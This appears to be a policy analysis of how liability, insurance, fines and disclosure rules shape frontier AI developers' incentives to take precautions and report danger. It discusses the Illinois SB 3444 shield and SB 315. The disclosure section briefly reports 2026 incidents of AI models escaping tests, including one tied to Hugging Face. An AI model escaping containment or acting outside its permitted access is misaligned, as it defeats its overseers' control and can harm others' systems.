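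A limit like this would weaken deterrence for a large AI developer. If its liability were capped at $13.5 billion, the precaution in the example would save it at most about $122 million a year, compared with $450 million under uncapped liability. Weaker deterrence is acceptable for nuclear power partly because a federal regulator licenses and inspects every plant. Insurers also check the plants. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers and adjusts its premiums according to what they find. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends the nuclear model for AI but accepts that it can't fully replace regulation.

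The shared layer may be more useful for AI than the limit. Suppose five developers, each with $50 billion, had to cover whatever one of them couldn't pay. A disaster at any of them would cost the group up to $250 billion, so one developer's precaution would save the group $2.25 billion a year. That developer still wouldn't take the precaution on its own, but the others would gain by insisting on it or sharing its cost. They also know more about AI than an ordinary insurer, so they could better judge whether the precaution worked.

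However, careful developers would have to pay for damage caused by a careless one, and a single disaster could bankrupt all five. Rivals might also be reluctant to let each other inspect their models. Nuclear operators have less to hide from one another because they mostly don't compete for the same customers.

### The state as insurer

In a sense, governments already insure against disasters, because they can't credibly promise to leave victims without help. Developers pay nothing for this protection. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge them for it. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the risk of a disaster too large for private insurance. Trout thinks this would give developers a clearer signal than the punitive damages Weil proposes.

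In the example, the state would have to cover the $450 billion that the developer can't pay. A fair fee would be $4.5 billion a year without the precaution and $450 million with it, so the precaution would save the developer $4.05 billion in fees. It would also save the developer $450 million in expected damages, bringing the total to $4.5 billion, the full benefit to society. The developer would now take the precaution.

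This works only if the government can estimate the risk. Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put the yearly risk above 1%, but the group had expected only 15% to do so, those who gave that answer would earn more. In theory, an expert who believes most of the others are honest earns the most by being honest too.

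A developer would still have a reason to understate its own risk, so Trout suggests ignoring its answers when setting its fee. The developer might then exaggerate the dangers of its rivals' models to raise their fees. The larger problem is that honest experts can all be wrong, and there is no record of AI disasters to check their answers against. If they put the risk at 0.1% when it was 1%, the fee would be a tenth of what it should be.

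Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A fee based only on this measure would encourage developers to train smaller models but not to make a model of a given size safer. It would resemble the nuclear fees that Trout criticises, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully. The experts would also have to assess each developer's safeguards.

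A common objection to state insurance is that taxpayers bear the losses while companies keep the profits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation could also lead countries to compete by weakening their AI rules. The objection is strongest when the cover is free or cheap. Trout and colleagues describe America's terrorism insurance programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. Charging developers a fee that matched the risk would answer most of the objection, but they would have an incentive to lobby for a lower one.

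### Collateral before deployment

A government could also make a developer set money aside before it releases a model. If the $50 billion developer had to deposit $10 billion for future victims, it couldn't pay that money to shareholders or pledge it to a bank, so the money would still be there for victims to claim. But the deposit would come out of the $50 billion the developer already has. The most it could lose would stay the same, and the precaution would still save it only $450 million a year.

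The state could instead require a minimum level of assets. In the example, only developers with more than $111 billion would take the precaution, so the minimum would have to be at least that high. Shavell objects that such rules exclude companies that could afford the average harm they cause but not the worst case. A chemical plant might have expected losses of $100,000 and a worst case of several million. The plant should operate if its owner would willingly pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, repeats the warning that these requirements can keep out companies with few assets. In AI, such requirements would favour the largest technology groups.

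Catastrophe bonds can bring in collateral from outside investors, who earn interest on the money they deposit but lose it if a specified disaster happens. The money is certain to be there because investors deposit the full amount in advance, but this also makes the bonds expensive. They provide only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market. Investors would also have to judge how dangerous a model was while knowing much less about it than its developer.

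### Fines before the disaster

Like liability, a fine based on turnover can't take more than a developer has, and a company already bankrupted by a disaster can't pay it. But an authority can fine a developer for a missing precaution while the developer still has money. The fine also needs to outweigh only what the developer gains by skipping the precaution, which is usually much less than the harm a disaster would do.

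In the example, the developer saves $1 billion a year by skipping the precaution and expects to pay $450 million more in damages, a net gain of $550 million. If its turnover is $20 billion, the EU's 3% cap allows a fine of $600 million. Together with liability, that fine would deter the developer if it had more than about a 92% chance of having to pay it, which is plausible for a safeguard that officials can easily check each year. If the chance were 50%, the fine would have to exceed $1.1 billion, which the developer could easily pay but the cap wouldn't allow. A $1 million fine under the American state laws would make almost no difference.

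The authority also has to know that the precaution is worth requiring. Shavell identified a problem that remains even when the rule is well chosen. After taking the precaution, the developer still imposes $500 million of expected harm a year but expects to pay only $50 million, so it may release models whose benefits don't justify the remaining risk. Unlike a fine for breaking a safety rule, a risk-based fee would discourage such releases.

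### Harms that no later payment can deter

If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to award or receive damages. A government couldn't pay for such a disaster either, as Trout acknowledges, so the fee would work as a tax on risk rather than as insurance. Developers might seem to have enough reason to be careful already, since they would die too.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race can remove a developer's reason to hold back for fear of disaster. Suppose two developers each believe that if they wait, the other will release an equally dangerous model. Each then faces the same chance of disaster whether it waits or not, so the danger no longer affects its choice, however terrible the disaster would be. Its choice affects only who wins if disaster is avoided. This conclusion depends on the winner taking nearly everything and on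 neither developer trusting the other to wait.

In Tan's model, making each developer liable for twice the loss it would itself suffer is enough to stop the race. Tan accepts that no court could collect the money after an extinction, but thinks the threat would still deter developers because they can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable. However, the threat deters a developer only up to the value of its assets. If 0.8 percentage points of the 1% yearly risk came from disasters that people would survive, the $50 billion developer would expect to pay $400 million a year. The other 0.2 points, the risk of extinction, would add nothing to that amount.

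## Which rules make developers look for and report danger

A developer that tests its model and finds a danger can fix it before anyone gets hurt, but the test also leaves a record that injured people can use in court. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability can therefore discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Most of the article defends negligence law as a way to govern AI, but it concludes that lawsuits alone are not enough.

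### What a test can prove in court

A company that looks for faults in its product risks bad publicity, and the possibility of lawsuits adds two more risks. A plaintiff has to show that the product caused the injury, and the company's own tests may be the best evidence of that. The tests can also show that the company knew about the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Lawyers know this pattern well from toxic chemical cases.

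Regulators can demand information, tests or recalls from makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods. Ramakrishnan thinks American AI developers have more reason to stay ignorant because they face no comparable regulator. Their ignorance also matters more, because the companies that build frontier models hold most of the expertise on them.

Tests can also help a company by showing that it took care. In the case over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI says in its defence that GPT-4o, the model he used, passed thorough testing, including tests about users' mental health. Raine's parents allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Both sides are relying on the same tests, and a company can't be sure in advance which side its records will help.

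### When ignorance is no defence

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes whether or not it knew of the danger, so it gains by finding any fault that is cheap to fix. But victims still have to prove that the model caused their injuries, and because a test record can help them do so, the developer may also have a reason not to test.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a fault that would do $1 billion of harm, and a $10 million test would reveal the fault. Victims have a 30% chance of proving that the model caused the harm, or 50% if there is a test record. The table gives the developer's expected costs under strict liability, assuming it fixes a fault only if that costs less than the expected damages.

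| Cost of fixing the fault | Victims' chance of proving the cause, without and with a test record | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 30%, 50% | $60 million | $30 million | Yes |
| $600 million | 30%, 50% | $60 million | $110 million | No |
| $600 million | 100%, 100% | $200 million | $130 million | Yes |

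In the second row, it would be better for society if the developer tested the model and fixed any fault, since the $600 million fix costs less than the harm. But the developer would release the faulty model anyway, so the test would only give it evidence against itself. Heavy punitive damages for ignoring a known fault would make it fix any fault it found. The test would then cost it $130 million on average, which would give it even more reason not to test.

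Strict liability works well in the third row because victims can always prove the cause. That may be realistic for a chatbot whose conversations the developer stores, but much less so for a cyberattack using a model that anyone can download, because the developer has no record of who used it. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can therefore reduce its liability by choosing the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, a court might find that choice careless, but strict liability provides no similar way to penalize it.

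Ignorance isn't a complete defence under negligence either. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that skipped a standard test could lose on the same reasoning. The rule helps much less with new dangers, for which no agreed test exists.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction" rule that would give developers less reason to stay ignorant of dangers. If a model did something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could infer negligence without seeing any internal documents. A judge could also require the developer to prove it had been careful, which would be hard without test records. But victims would have to prove causation, so the developer in the second row might still prefer not to know.

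### Whether openness protects careful developers

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) claims the opposite, that transparency reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. American courts can treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, so a company that documents how it followed one has a better defence. The paper cites research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good risk-management records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get.

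This is plausible for a company that knows its records are good. But nuclear operators and aircraft software makers have to keep extensive safety records, so their experience doesn't show that a company gains by speaking when it could stay silent. In the second row of the table, the test has an 80% chance of finding nothing. The test would be worthwhile only if a clean result saved the developer more than $62.5 million in other lawsuits.

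Openness can also hurt a developer that breaks its public promises. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that companies have a plan to halt development if an AI system becomes unacceptably risky. Kierans and colleagues think many frontier developers lack such a plan and may already be negligent, partly because these developers have publicly acknowledged the risks and committed to safety standards. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less.

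### A fine against an admission

A fine for failing to report an incident gives a developer a reason to speak, but only if silence costs more than the lawsuits a report would invite. Suppose a model injures several people who don't know what caused their injuries. If the developer reports the incident, it expects to pay L in damages. If it stays silent, there is a probability q that the incident comes out anyway, and the developer then pays L plus a fine F. Reporting is cheaper if:

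F > L × (1 − q) / q

With L at $40 million, the fine would have to be at least this large:

| Chance that the incident comes out anyway | Fine needed to make reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 20% | $160 million |
| 50% | $40 million |
| 90% | $4.4 million |

A $1 million state fine would lead a developer to report an incident only if it thought the incident had at least about a 98% chance of being discovered. The $600 million EU maximum from the earlier examples would do so at any chance above about 6%.

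One of Ramakrishnan's proposals would tie the penalty to the damages. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra if it hadn't discovered and disclosed the incident, or hadn't taken reasonable steps to do so. If the law tripled the damages for concealment, reporting would cost less than concealment whenever the chance of discovery was above one in three, regardless of the size of the damages. At a 20% chance, damages would have to be more than quintupled. This approach still depends on victims finding out what hurt them and winning in court.

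A duty to report can also give developers a reason not to look for incidents. In Illinois, the 72-hour deadline starts when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A company that doesn't monitor its models may never learn those facts. The Illinois law partly addresses this by requiring regular summaries of how developers assess the risks of using models internally. OpenAI's proposal that California require monitoring during training and evaluation would also help, but Constantin reports that it covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It might not cover a model that escaped from a test but didn't break into anyone's systems.

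The disclosures of 2026 show that lawsuits don't silence developers completely. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's voluntary report on the Hugging Face incident. Officials then began asking questions, so openness had a drawback. But Hugging Face might well have traced the attack without OpenAI's report, which would put q close to 100%. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to ask for a stronger law afterwards. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could hold back OpenAI's competitors and help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it takes safety seriously. Three disclosures also can't show how many incidents companies have kept secret.

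### Illinois's proposed shield

A legislature could make it less risky for developers to be open about danger by protecting them from lawsuits, instead of penalizing silence. The Illinois General Assembly considered this in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). The bill's shield covered "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

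To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results at release. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, its danger thresholds and its safeguards, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could black out trade secrets and security details. If it reasonably expected a new model to be no more dangerous than one it had already evaluated, it didn't have to publish anything new.

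OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. A spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil called its approach "pretty indefensible", and Anat Lior said intent or recklessness isn't the usual test for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities.

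In May OpenAI changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state and national rules, and that some people had taken the company's silence about the shield as an endorsement. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because the shield was the bill's central provision, an OpenAI spokesperson had defended the bill's approach a month earlier, and the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, the disavowal makes OpenAI's support for the bill weaker evidence that the company wanted to escape damages.

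The bill never left committee. The Senate extended its deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315 instead.

### Publishing a report and taking care

The best argument for shielding developers from liability is that society needs information about catastrophic risks more than it needs the threat of damages. A developer that no longer feared lawsuits could test for the worst dangers and publish what it found so that others could learn from it. The shield would also take less from victims than the size of a disaster suggests if the disaster bankrupted the developer, because they couldn't collect most of their losses anyway. Dean Ball, who has written about AI regulation with Ramakrishnan, thinks the industry could easily rally behind a federal standard that shields developers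 from most liability in return for other duties, according to an article reposted on the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules* page.

SB 3444 would have been a poor version of this bargain. Its shield started at $1 billion of damage, which the largest developers could easily pay, so it would have removed liability in many cases where liability works. A developer could also have owed hundreds of millions of dollars if its carelessness led to 99 deaths, but nothing if it led to 100.

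The bill also required developers to disclose very little in return, and they didn't have to report accidents after release. Most accidents would be too small for the shield to cover, so admitting to one could still lead to lawsuits, as in the $40 million example.

The recklessness condition could even have left developers better off not knowing about a danger. Recklessness usually means disregarding a known risk, so a developer that discovered a danger and released the model anyway could lose its protection, while one that had written an undemanding protocol and never discovered the danger would keep it. A published protocol shows what a company has promised to do, but a company that promises two easy tests and runs them may still not have taken reasonable care. Audits don't fully solve this problem. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains that auditors under SB 315 check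 whether companies comply with their own standards.

### Protecting the report

A legislature can protect a developer's report without shielding the developer from every lawsuit, for example by keeping the report confidential. SB 315 exempts some information from public-records requests, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Officials can then compare incidents at several developers without publishing details that might help attackers. But victims may never learn what injured them, and outside researchers can't check whether officials responded well. Confidentiality also gives a developer limited protection, since a plaintiff who already suspects the model can ask a court to order the developer to hand over its records.

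A stronger protection would stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence. American law already bars National Transportation Safety Board accident reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages from the accident, though plaintiffs can prove the same facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI could cover the report a developer files but not the test results and logs behind it. Otherwise a developer could keep any damaging document out of evidence by attaching it to a report.

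Suppose such a rule cut the expected damages after a report from $40 million to $10 million, but a developer that hid the incident still faced the full $40 million if it was discovered. At a 20% chance of discovery, a $10 million fine would be enough to make reporting worthwhile, compared with $160 million without the rule. At any chance above 25%, the developer would report even without a fine. Some victims would recover less under the rule, so it makes most sense for incidents that would otherwise stay secret.

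Courts could also treat compliance with a good standard as partial evidence of care. That would reward a developer for testing but still let a jury decide that it should have done more. American courts already treat industry custom this way. In a 1932 case, a court found that tugboats needed working radios even though most tugs didn't have them. If compliance were a complete defence, a developer would have no legal reason to go beyond the standard. Kierans and colleagues would offer a larger reward by capping the liability of developers that a federal body certifies as safe. Certification would at least be harder to get than a shield based on a protocol the developer wrote itself.

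Partial credit works only if someone independent can judge the tests. Ramakrishnan notes that many leading outside evaluators used to work for the developers they examine and rely on those companies to grant access to models voluntarily. An evaluator that upset a developer could lose its access. Legislators who want courts to give weight to outside evaluations would therefore first have to give evaluators a legal right to examine the models.
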